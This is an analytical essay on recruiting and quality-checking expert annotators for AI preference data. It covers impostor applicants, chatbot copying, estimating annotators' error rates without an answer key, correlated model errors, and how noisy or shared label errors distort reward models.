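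Annotation companies often use software to interview applicants. In the account published by 凤凰网, a Mercor applicant spoke to "Melvin", a faceless male voice that seemed to have read her CV and asked specific questions about it. Such questions test whether an applicant can talk consistently about the CV. Someone who lied on the CV can prepare answers in advance or get them from a chatbot that has a copy.

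Applicants can also get help during the interview. Rumage (2026) reports in *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* that tools which generate answers in real time are becoming more common in virtual interviews. An advert on the recruitment site hackajob for people to review recordings of Mercor's interviews describes spotting this help as the most difficult part of the work. Reviewers look at eye movements, odd timing and how much an answer sounds like AI. An honest expert could show one of these signs just by looking away from the screen to think.

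The reviewers also investigate profiles that Mercor's fraud-detection system has flagged, checking claims about education, jobs and awards by searching online, for example on LinkedIn. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, so a match may show only that the applicant made the same claim in both places. A university's staff page or a published paper is better evidence because someone else controls it.

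### Why rare expertise attracts impostors

Survey researchers have studied false claims like these more closely than annotation companies have, at least in public. Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, ran four studies on Mechanical Turk and found that a substantial number of workers misreported their demographics or the products they owned to qualify. Some were responding to openly stated requirements, while others guessed the requirements after being turned away from an earlier study or seeing similar ones.

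Applicants to annotation projects can learn which credentials to claim, because the adverts usually state the desired degree. Someone rejected for lacking a doctorate can falsely claim one in the next application.

Chandler and Paolacci also found that impostors can make up a large proportion of responses when a study looks for a rare group, even if most people answer honestly. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a project, and 100 of them are experts in the subject and say so. If 2% of the other 9,900 falsely claim to be experts, that adds 198 people. Then 98% of the applicants have told the truth, but only 100 of the 298 who claim expertise, or 34%, are experts.

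A test improves matters if impostors usually fail it. If 90% of experts and 10% of impostors pass, the project hires 90 experts and about 20 impostors, so 82% of those hired are real. If a language model lets 80% of the impostors pass, about 158 of them get through and the share of real experts falls to 36%. In general, the share is

real share = e·p / [e·p + (1 − e)·c·q]

where e is the share of experts among applicants, c is the share of non-experts who claim to be experts, and p and q are the pass rates of experts and impostors. The formula gives these results for subjects of different rarity, with c still at 2%:

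| Experts among applicants | Real share of claimants | If 10% of impostors pass a test | If 80% of impostors pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 98% | 86% |
| 1% | 34% | 82% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 31% | 5% |

The number of real experts shrinks from row to row, but the number of impostors hardly changes because almost all applicants are non-experts in every row. When one applicant in a thousand knows the subject, more than two-thirds of those who pass even the good test are impostors.

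The 2% is a guess, and small changes to it make a large difference. If 5% made false claims, only 17% of claimants in the middle row would be real experts. Expert annotation pays far more than a survey, which might raise the rate of false claims, while background checks might lower it. Recruiters also have some control over e. A recruiter who writes to every cardiologist on a hospital's staff list starts with a much better pool than one who advertises $100 an hour on social media.

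The pass rates are close to what a modest test would produce. Suppose each claimant judges 20 two-option items and must get 14 right to pass. With the accuracies assumed earlier, 98% of experts would pass, and 6% of people who guess. But 79% of people who copy a model's answers would also pass, because the model is right on 75% of items. A real specialist from a neighbouring field who is right 70% of the time would have a 61% chance of passing.

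A second test helps only if it catches impostors who passed the first. If it had the same pass rates, 90% for experts and 10% for impostors, and its errors were independent of the first test's, 98% of those who passed both would be real experts, but the two tests together would turn away 19 of the original 100 experts. But an impostor who used a chatbot on the first test will probably use one on the second.

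Average accuracy may not reveal how many annotators are experts, or whether the rest are guessing or copying a chatbot. If 82% of those hired are experts and the rest guess, their labels will be right about 79% of the time. If only 36% are experts and the rest keep copying the chatbot they used to get hired, the labels will also be right about 79% of the time, even though nearly two-thirds of them came from the chatbot.

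### How well a real degree predicts accuracy

Even if a recruiter has confirmed every degree, annotators may differ a great deal in how often they are right. The GPQA test set gives some idea of how much. To build it, Rein and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers who held or were working towards a doctorate to write hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same subject then tried to answer them, as did people with similar qualifications in other subjects, who could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

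| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 65% |
| Specialists, leaving out clear mistakes they recognised afterwards | 74% |
| Highly educated people from other subjects | 34% |
| Guessing among four options | 25% |

Scores depended heavily on the subject of the doctorate. People with comparable training in other subjects did only nine percentage points better than guessing, even with a search engine. A recruiter who confirms that an applicant has a PhD without checking the subject therefore learns very little about how the applicant will do on questions like these.

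People with the right doctorate still got about a third of the answers wrong. Some of those errors may be the fault of the questions, since a specialist who disagrees with the answer key isn't always mistaken. To compare these scores with the accuracies assumed earlier, suppose that people either know an answer or guess. A score of 65% with four options then corresponds to about 77% with two, and 34% corresponds to 56%. The assumed 85% for an expert looks generous on material this hard.

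The gap between specialists and outsiders is probably smaller in most annotation work than in GPQA, whose question writers tried to produce problems that outsiders could not solve even with the web. GPQA is more like the "stumpers" that Mercor asks for. Comparing two chatbot answers about a common cold requires less specialised knowledge, and a careful nurse might do it as well as a professor of virology.

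A degree also doesn't show how careful someone is or how recently they have practised. A cardiologist who moved into hospital management in 2010 keeps the title but may not know the current dosing guidelines. Some of the GPQA specialists' mistakes did not come from ignorance, since their accuracy rises from 65% to 74% after excluding errors they recognised once they saw the answer. Stricter diploma checks would not prevent these errors, which call for a second look at the item.

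GPQA would no longer work as a take-home entrance exam. By the end of 2025, leading language models were correctly answering more than 90% of the questions in its most selective subset. An unqualified applicant with a chatbot would outscore an honest specialist, so a recruiter who hired the top scorers would mostly hire cheaters.

### What each check establishes

No single check covers identity, credential and competence together, and each has its own way of failing:

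| Check | What a pass establishes | How an unqualified annotator can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and live photograph | A real person with that name opened the account | The owner passes and then rents the account out |
| Professional register, university or former employer | Someone of that name holds the licence, degree or job | The applicant uses a real doctor's name, or the licence covers another specialty |
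| Supervised test | The person present could answer those questions that day | Hidden help, or a different person does the paid work |
| Work sample | The account can deliver good work on this kind of item | A model or a friend produced the sample |

Verifying an expert's credentials takes both an identity check and a registry check. A medical register can confirm that a Dr. Anna Weber is a licensed cardiologist, but an impostor can find her name there and apply under it. Checking the applicant's face against a photo ID links the applicant to the name. Asking for a new photograph at random moments during paid work also makes it harder to rent out the account, although honest annotators may resent the intrusion.

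Many countries publish lists of licensed doctors and lawyers, often with their specialty, but there is usually no such list for mineral exploration geophysicists or archivists. To check their credentials, a recruiter has to contact a university or a former employer, which takes days. Mercor can hire much faster than that. 凤凰网 described an offer that came on a Sunday evening, with work starting 45 minutes after signing, although the recruit had already gone through Mercor's onboarding for an earlier project.

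Recruiters discover some frauds by comparing applicants with each other. After advertising a technical job, The Markup (2026) received more than 400 applications in 12 hours and noticed the same email addresses and phone numbers under different names. Checking for such repeats by computer takes almost no effort. The check catches careless groups more than lone impostors, and two honest colleagues could share an office number, so a match is a reason to look closer.

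A test now needs supervision to be useful, because models can answer the questions. Holding it in a room with an invigilator and no phones can bring the impostors' pass rate back towards 10%. Webcam supervision is cheaper but easier to defeat, and it produces false accusations. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that Scale marked some workers as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned" in lists it left open to the public in 2025.

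The order of the checks affects their cost. If each of the 20 test items takes half an hour and the project pays applicants $100 an hour, testing one claimant costs $1,000. Testing all 298 costs $298,000, or about $3,000 for each of the 98 experts who pass. If a quick register check first removes nine in ten impostors, about 120 claimants remain. Testing them costs $120,000, or about $1,200 per expert, not counting the register checks.

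Work samples come closest to measuring what the developer wants, because the applicant does the same task as in the paid work. They can also identify good applicants whom the other checks would reject, such as the pharmacist with no cardiology post. However, someone qualified has to judge a sample rubric on an unusual heart condition, and in a small field that person may have trained the applicant.

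## Why a few experts cannot check one another

A manager who can't find an outside judge for a rubric on a rare heart condition can still give the project's two or three specialists the same items and compare their answers. This usually shows who is careless in a group of a hundred annotators, but it may show nothing in a group of three. If two of the three are copying a chatbot, their matching answers can make the honest specialist look like the worst.

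### Two annotators leave too many unknowns

Suppose two doctors mark the same chatbot answers as dangerous or safe. For each answer, both say dangerous, both say safe, only the first says dangerous, or only the second does. The shares of these four results add up to 100%, so the manager learns only three independent numbers. That isn't enough to work out the five unknowns: how common dangerous answers are, how often each doctor misses one, and how often each doctor raises a false alarm.

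Very different pairs of annotators can therefore produce identical data. Under the assumptions used so far, two experts who are each right 85% of the time agree on 74.5% of items. An expert who is never wrong and a colleague who is right 74.5% of the time also agree on 74.5% of items. In each pair, both annotators choose A on 37.25% of items and B on another 37.25%, and kappa is 0.49. With the second pair, the manager should keep one person's labels and ignore the other's, but cannot tell this from the votes.

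Assuming that the more senior doctor is always right makes the junior one look less accurate. If both doctors are right 85% of the time, the junior will appear to be right only 74.5% of the time, because the junior is marked wrong for correctly disagreeing with the senior's mistakes. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives the example of computer diagnosis, which looks worse than it is when researchers score it against a physician whom they assume to be right.

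### What a third annotator adds

With R annotators and yes-or-no labels, there are 2R + 1 unknowns and 2^R − 1 independent frequencies. With three annotators, there are seven of each. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) concludes that at least three annotators are needed to estimate all the error rates without extra assumptions about their values. The same minimum applies to scales with more than two options.

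The calculation is short when both options are equally common and nobody favours either. Let a₁₂ be the share of items on which annotators 1 and 2 agree, and let m₁₂ = 2a₁₂ − 1. This is 0 for two people who toss coins and 1 for two people who always agree. If the annotators' errors are independent, then

m₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. Three annotators give three such equations, and solving them gives

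p₁ = ½ + ½ √(m₁₂ m₁₃ / m₂₃)

Three experts who agree with each other on 74.5% of items have m = 0.49 for every pair. The square root is 0.7, so each is right 85% of the time. The manager has found their accuracy without knowing a single correct answer. (A negative square root fits equally well and would mean that everyone is right 15% of the time, so the manager also has to assume that the annotators are better than chance.)

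*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) sets out a version that works when one answer is more common than the other. Let μ be the true share of "yes" items, and let δ be how much more likely an annotator is to say "yes" when that is correct than when it is wrong. For independent errors, the covariance between two annotators' labels is

C₁₂ = μ(1 − μ) δ₁ δ₂

and the corresponding three-way quantity is T = μ(1 − μ)(1 − 2μ) δ₁ δ₂ δ₃. Combining them removes the annotators altogether:

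T² / (C₁₂ C₁₃ C₂₃) = 1 / (μ(1 − μ)) − 4

The manager can compute the left side from the votes alone, then solve for μ and for each annotator's error rates. This works only if all three annotators are informative, because an uninformative annotator has a δ of zero, which would mean dividing by zero.

Walter and Irwig apply the idea to three experienced radiologists who separately read chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills. The readers were looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men and none saw it in 1,513. Putting the full set of counts into the equation above gives a true share of 5.4%, the same as Walter and Irwig's own estimate. Their estimates for each reader were:

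| Reader | False alarms | Missed cases | Missed cases if the majority is treated as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 35.6% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 25.1% | 15.8% |

The last column shows how much a simple majority vote overstates the accuracy of its own members. The better estimates are also very imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points for missed cases, because only about 90 of the 1,692 men had the condition.

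Reader 2 looks the least accurate. Walter and Irwig say he may instead have been using different diagnostic criteria, or readers 1 and 3 may have been making the same mistakes. Three annotators' votes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven frequencies, so none are left for testing whether the errors were independent.

The best-known method for larger groups comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). It was designed to estimate how often individual clinicians made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It counts each annotator's errors as if those answers were right, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to annotators who made fewer errors. It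 repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. This requires estimating 60 error rates, 12 for each anaesthetist, plus three numbers for how common each grade of fitness is. Walter and Irwig warn that estimating so many quantities is likely to give unstable results unless the sample is very large. The same problem would arise with a panel of cardiologists scoring a few dozen rubrics.

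*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the Dawid-Skene model a "workhorse" of crowdsourcing and says its key assumption is that annotators make errors independently. The repeated calculation finds the error rates that best explain the votes if that assumption is true, so it doesn't test the assumption.

### Two annotators and two kinds of item

Some fields are so narrow that a third specialist isn't available. Hui and Walter found a way to estimate error rates with only two, if both judge items from two populations and the correct answer is "yes" more often in one population than in the other. Their answers give three independent frequencies per population, or six in total. This matches the number of unknowns, which are two error rates for each specialist and the true share of "yes" in each population.

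They tested the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a study at a Missouri sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis. It also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test missed 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

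The agreement is encouraging, but those 362 patients came from the same sanatorium study and can't be used to check the false alarms. Hui and Walter also say that independent errors are a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests are not a very good example of that.

A developer could copy the design by giving two doctors one batch of ordinary chatbot answers, in which dangerous advice is rare, and one from a weak model that often gives bad advice. The design works only if each doctor's error rate is the same in both batches. This is doubtful, because a weak model's mistakes are probably more obvious, and because a doctor who has just seen twenty dangerous answers may be quicker to suspect the next one.

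The method also fails badly if both doctors take their answers from the same chatbot, because they then agree on every item in both batches. The only solution in which they do better than chance is one in which neither makes a mistake.

### A panel of three with two copiers

Three honest experts who are each right 85% of the time do well as a panel. All three are right on 61.4% of items and exactly two are right on another 32.5%, so the majority is right 93.9% of the time. The effect of replacing some of them with people who copy the same model, right 75% of the time, is as follows:

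| Copiers among three | Majority right | Average agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 74.5% |
| 1 | 91.4% | 69.8% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 78.3% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 100% |

One copier does limited damage and also lowers agreement, which might prompt the manager to investigate. With two copiers, two of the three votes come from the model, so accuracy falls to the model's own 75%. Average agreement rises above that of the honest panel, because the two copiers always agree with each other and this more than makes up for their lower agreement with the expert. A manager watching average agreement would think the panel had improved.

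The copiers outvote the expert on every item where they disagree, although the expert is right on most of those items. The expert's labels alone would have been more accurate.

Dawid and Skene's method makes this worse. Its starting point is the majority vote, which is simply the model's answer. Measured against that, the copiers never make a mistake and the expert is wrong on 32.5% of items. These numbers explain the votes perfectly, so the calculation stops there:

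| Annotator | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First copier | 75% | 100% |
| Second copier | 75% | 100% |
| Honest expert | 85% | 67.5% |

Long before chatbots, Walter and Irwig described how an observer can look less skilful because the other observers make the same errors as one another. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Dawid and Skene's method separated honest workers from cheats well when few workers copied a model, but its performance dropped sharply as the share who did so rose towards a fifth.

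The conditioned agreement score described earlier removes whatever the developer's own model can predict. If the two copiers used that model, all three annotators score zero. Zero is the right score for the copiers, whose labels add nothing to the model's. The expert also gets zero because the score rewards only information that two people share beyond the model, and nobody else on the panel has any. A manager can learn from the score that the panel's agreement is worthless, but not that one of its members is worth keeping.

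Comparing each annotator directly with the model would expose exact copies, but only if the manager has guessed which model to use.

A fourth annotator would reveal that something was wrong. Four people produce 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six to test whether their errors are independent. If they are, m for one pair times m for the other pair gives the same product however the four are paired. With two copiers and two honest experts, pairing the copiers together and the experts together gives 1 × 0.49 = 0.49, while pairing each copier with an expert gives 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12. The mismatch is obvious with enough items, although Walter and Irwig caution that such tests may have low power.

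The votes still wouldn't show who was at fault, because two explanations fit them equally well. In one, two people copied a model and the other two judged honestly. In the other, the model's answer is always right, two people make no mistakes, and the other two have picked up the same bad habits.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) prove a general result of this kind for pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges both accept one claim and reject the other, swapping which claim is true turns a correct agreement into a shared mistake without changing any verdict. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that, without an outside anchor or further assumptions, numerical scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share.

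Judges who contradict themselves are an exception. If two judges each accept both a claim and its opposite, they must share at least one error, which can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on open-weight language models, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, but self-contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. A developer could similarly show doctors the same two answers again in reverse order. That would expose people who click at random, but not someone copying a consistent chatbot.

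### Larger panels and better models

A larger panel is much harder to capture. Eleven honest experts would have a majority that was right 99.7% of the time, and the effect of copiers would be:

| Copiers among eleven | Majority right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 99.1% |
| 4 | 92.9% |
| 5 | 84.4% |
| 6 or more | 75.0% |

Two annotators who copy a model's labels can outvote the third member of a panel of three, but they hardly affect a panel of eleven. This is partly because two is a much larger share of three, but the larger panel is also safer when each annotator is equally likely to copy. If each has a one-in-five chance of copying, independently of the others, copiers will be the majority in about 10% of panels of three and 1% of panels of eleven. Seven copiers among eleven would be as harmful as two among three, but this is unlikely to happen by chance.

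It could easily happen for a common reason, such as a deadline or unusually confusing instructions. Eleven labels would also cost $550 at the $50 per comparison used earlier, compared with $150 for three. A small country may not have eleven tax law experts to ask.

The argument so far assumes that the model is worse than the experts. If the model is right 95% of the time, a panel with two copiers is 95% accurate, compared with 93.9% for three honest experts, so the developer gets better labels. This could well happen on tasks where current models beat specialists.

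How accurate a model must be for copying to help depends on how many people copy. One copier improves a panel of three if the model is more accurate than the expert it replaces, which here means above 85%. Two copiers improve it only if the model is more accurate than the whole honest panel, at 93.9%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, one copier would therefore raise the panel's accuracy to 95.2%, and two would lower it to 90%. Developers could limit the model to one vote if they knew about the copying, but otherwise they couldn't tell which of these cases applied.

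### How often models make the same mistakes

Two annotators who use different chatbots might seem to restore some independence. How much they restore depends on whether different models fail on the same items. For two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use gives

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

Two models that are each wrong on 25% of items would both be wrong on 6.25% of all items if their errors were independent, and on 25% if they were always wrong on the same items.

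Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the broadest comparison, using more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that models' mistakes will not become more varied as models improve.

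These percentages don't apply directly to preference labels, because when there are only two options, two models that are both wrong must choose the same one. For these labels, the relevant measure is how often both models are wrong on the same item.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini from 2024 and 2025. One of the tests was close to an annotator's work: choosing the better of two chatbot answers, where the right choice was known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.44. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth is

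k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which for nine judges gives 2.0. The majority was right 92.7% of the time and the best single model 95.5%.

Agreement among all nine models was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems. In Kohli's main test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the full set, slightly worse than a simple majority vote at 72%.

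Choosing models from different companies helped little. The three pairs with the most closely correlated errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation. Gorbett and colleagues also found that errors were less correlated between model families than within them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed.

Specialist subjects show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement may be automatic, since a question that only one model missed has only one wrong answer. The models' majority vote is clearer evidence. It was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model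 was right on 98.4%.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that four models were unanimously wrong on only six of 198 problems, and on inspection only four of these were real shared errors. In one, all four models applied the same simplifying assumption to a physics problem and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. This 2% rate is low, but still far higher than independent errors would produce. If four models were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, they would all be wrong on about one problem in 10,000.

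Some high error correlations are partly due to how researchers measure them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who put every question near 50%, with small unrelated variations, would have highly correlated errors because both errors include the same outcome.

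*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that a good measure of excess agreement has to allow for some questions being hard. Depending on how the analyst does so, the excess can almost disappear. In a majority vote, however, two wrong labels copied from models outvote one honest expert, whether the models erred because the question is hard or because they learned from the same web pages.

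Correlation matters more for judging the honest panel. If the same questions are hard for everyone, experts' errors will also be correlated, and the 93.9% will be too high. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. At 0.16, two experts who are each right 85% of the time would both be wrong on 4.3% of items, compared with 2.3% if their errors were independent. Kohli's comparison probably favours people, because the majority human label served as the answer key, so a mistake that most people made would count as correct.

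Specialists who trained together could be much more alike than crowd workers. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that if the biases of twelve evaluators have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their judgments reduces bias only as much as averaging those of 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their random errors still average out, so the panel is more consistent than one member but almost as biased.

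Even people who use the same chatbot may not submit identical labels, because a model can answer differently each time. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions. Applying these figures to the panel of one honest expert and two copiers gives:

| What the two copiers use | Error correlation | Majority right | Average agreement |
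|---|---|---|---|
| Different models with unrelated errors | 0 | 88.1% | 65.8% |
| Different models, as in Kohli's preference test | 0.44 | 82.4% | 71.3% |
| Separate runs of the same model | 0.68 | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| Identical answers | 1 | 75.0% | 78.3% |

As the correlation rises, the labels get worse but agreement increases. Above a correlation of 0.24, the developer would get better labels from the honest expert alone than with the two copiers included. The measured values come from other tasks and older models, so the middle rows are only rough guides.

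Copying may be hardest to notice when annotators use separate runs of the same model. Average agreement is then 74.3%, compared with 74.5% for an honest panel, and no two annotators give identical answers. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate the copiers' accuracy at about 94% and the expert's at 70%.

### How the failures feed one another

If two annotators on a panel of three copy a model's answer, it becomes the majority label, whatever their reasons for copying. One might be an impostor who can't judge the item and the other a qualified specialist who is tired. Suppose that 10% of annotators are impostors who always copy. If nobody else copies, the model's answer wins a majority on 2.8% of items. If there are no impostors but every annotator copies on a random 15% of items when tired, it wins a majority on 6.1%. If both happen, 23.5% of labels are copies and the model's answer wins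 a majority on 14.0% of items, compared with 8.9% if the two effects simply added together.

Annotators are more likely to want help with hard items, so they may copy from a chatbot on the same ones. If all three members of a panel copy from the same chatbot on the hardest fifth of the items, the developer gets no human judgment on that fifth. If each member instead copied on an independently chosen random fifth, two or more would copy on the same item only about 10% of the time. The model is also most likely to be wrong on the hardest items.

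Some evidence suggests that impostors rely on models. Scale AI's Bulba Experts project had both GPT-generated submissions and unchecked credentials, though its documents don't show that the people with unchecked credentials submitted the GPT-generated work. An unsupervised entrance test would also select for impostors who copy a model, because they usually pass while those who guess usually fail. Nearly all the impostors who got in would therefore already know that a chatbot could do the work.

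The claim that tired experts turn to models is an inference. The fatigue studies described earlier didn't measure chatbot use, and the reasons annotators gave for using a model don't clearly include tiredness. Tired experts probably do sometimes use models as a shortcut, but this could be anywhere from rare to routine.

There is better evidence that annotators and reviewers overlap. On large projects the reviewer is usually another contractor. In narrow fields overlap may be unavoidable, even in careful academic work. The Colombian law benchmark had three specialist evaluators for ten areas of law, and a single evaluator covered most areas. A committee made up of a legal assistant and the same evaluator then approved each item. Nobody independently labelled the items a second time. One approved question had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

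That case shows how thin expert review can be, but nothing suggests that those evaluators copied a model. It is again an inference that reviewers on commercial projects use the same chatbots as the people they check, supported by the machine-learning conference where some reviewers used models after agreeing not to. If an annotator copies a model on 400 items, 100 labels will be wrong. An honest expert reviewer would question 85 of these, along with 45 correct ones. A reviewer who pasted the items into the same chatbot would question none. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when one model graded another. The grader marked mistakes it shared with the other model as correct, and so overrated models weaker than itself.

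Management decisions could then make the pool worse. If a company dropped the annotator who agreed least with colleagues, it would drop the honest expert from the panel with two copiers. The majority label would still be right 75% of the time, so the output would not change, but the two remaining annotators would agree on everything. In a small specialty, the replacement would come from a pool with one fewer real expert. If the company couldn't find a replacement, specialists on its other panels would have to take on the extra hours.

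## What faulty labels do to models and tests

A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so some labeling mistakes cancel out. Fewer do when the mistakes push the model in the same direction.

### Random flips and shared errors

Suppose that a share p of competent doctors would prefer answer A, and that annotators click the wrong button on a random fraction e of items. The recorded share for A is then

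p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 90% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, but 20% of labels are reversed at random, A will win 74% of the recorded comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this reduces the gap between the answers' scores from 2.2 points to 1.05. The reward model still ranks A first, but by about half as much.

As long as fewer than 50% of labels are flipped at random, the recorded majority still favors the right choice on average, so more data helps. On a close pair, where 55% of doctors prefer A, about 270 clean labels give a 95% chance that the majority chooses A. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, it takes about 750. Developers seldom collect that many labels for one pair, but a reward model can average over many similar pairs.

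Shared errors behave differently. Suppose that nobody misclicks, but 20% of annotators copy a chatbot that always picks the longer, friendlier answer B:

| Doctors who prefer A | Recorded share with 20% random flips | Recorded share with 20% copying the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 72% |
| 75% | 65% | 60% |
| 60% | 56% | 48% |

The copied labels reverse the result for the closest pair, and collecting more labels the same way makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. An outdated guideline that many doctors follow would have the same effect, and a small panel would miss it.

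In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a simplified linear model. Its training labels are right on half the cases and off by a small amount δ on the other half. If the developer trains on all the examples and then fine-tunes on a small clean set, the expected error stays above a fixed multiple of δ², however many faulty examples there are. If the developer instead uses the clean set to choose which examples to train on, the error can fall to zero.

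### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowd workers' preferences, and trained two small reward models on the result. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50%.

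The gap between the scores shrank much faster. For a model with 86 million parameters, it halved when Wu swapped 16% of the labels, and for one with 2 billion, it halved at 33%. The formula above gives similar figures. If a reward model learned the recorded shares exactly, its gap would halve at 19% for pairs with a 90% preference and at about 25% for very close pairs.

When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, 11% of the reward model's preferences flipped. If all gaps had shrunk equally instead, the harm would have been small. The models also relied more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

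To test how swapped labels affect a chatbot's output, Wu had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the choices with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and disappeared when half were swapped. Yet every corrupted model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. Because the original labels are noisy too, the experiment measures how far the models moved from those labels, not exactly how far they moved from the truth.

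Errors on hard items did more damage than errors on easy ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the hardest 30% of pairs, those with the smallest score gaps, 40% of the smaller model's preferences flipped, nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%). Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps flipped only 23%. This is worrying if annotators turn to a chatbot mostly on hard items, although a chatbot would get some of those labels right, whereas Wu reversed them all.

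Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, and labels on a seven-level scale from "much worse" to "much better". They replaced some labels with a random level and, in separate runs, moved some by one level. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was:

| Share of labels changed | Random level | Moved one level |
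|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

Replacing a label with a random level puts it on the wrong side of the scale only three times in seven, so randomizing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of them. That lowered the score by four points on this test but did not lower it on a second test, RM-Bench. The model did better on RewardBench's reasoning questions with 75% random labels than with 50%, so small differences may be due to chance.

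Afsharrad and colleagues moved each label up or down one level with equal probability, so the changes largely cancelled out. Although they describe these changes as systematic, like those of an annotator who overstates every preference, the experiment provides little reassurance about a doctor who becomes steadily more lenient.

Real datasets already contain a lot of noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. Agreement rates suggest a lower figure. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers 63% of the time, which would mean that each side was right on about 75% of pairs if they were equally accurate and made independent errors. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that training on HH-RLHF produced better results after flipping the 25% of labels that a model disputed, so the model must often have been right.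 Some of the labels counted as noise are probably close calls with no correct answer.

The errors aren't spread evenly, since complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates the chance that each item's label is flipped, instead of using a single rate e. In expert work, a low average error rate can hide a high one on the few questions that needed an expert.

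Annotators may not notice when a label differs from the choice they made. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between two answers and then justify their choice. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps. A sensible explanation from an annotator therefore doesn't prove that their choice was recorded correctly. Wu also mentions a scoring bug that went unnoticed for months in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

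### Model-made labels at human prices

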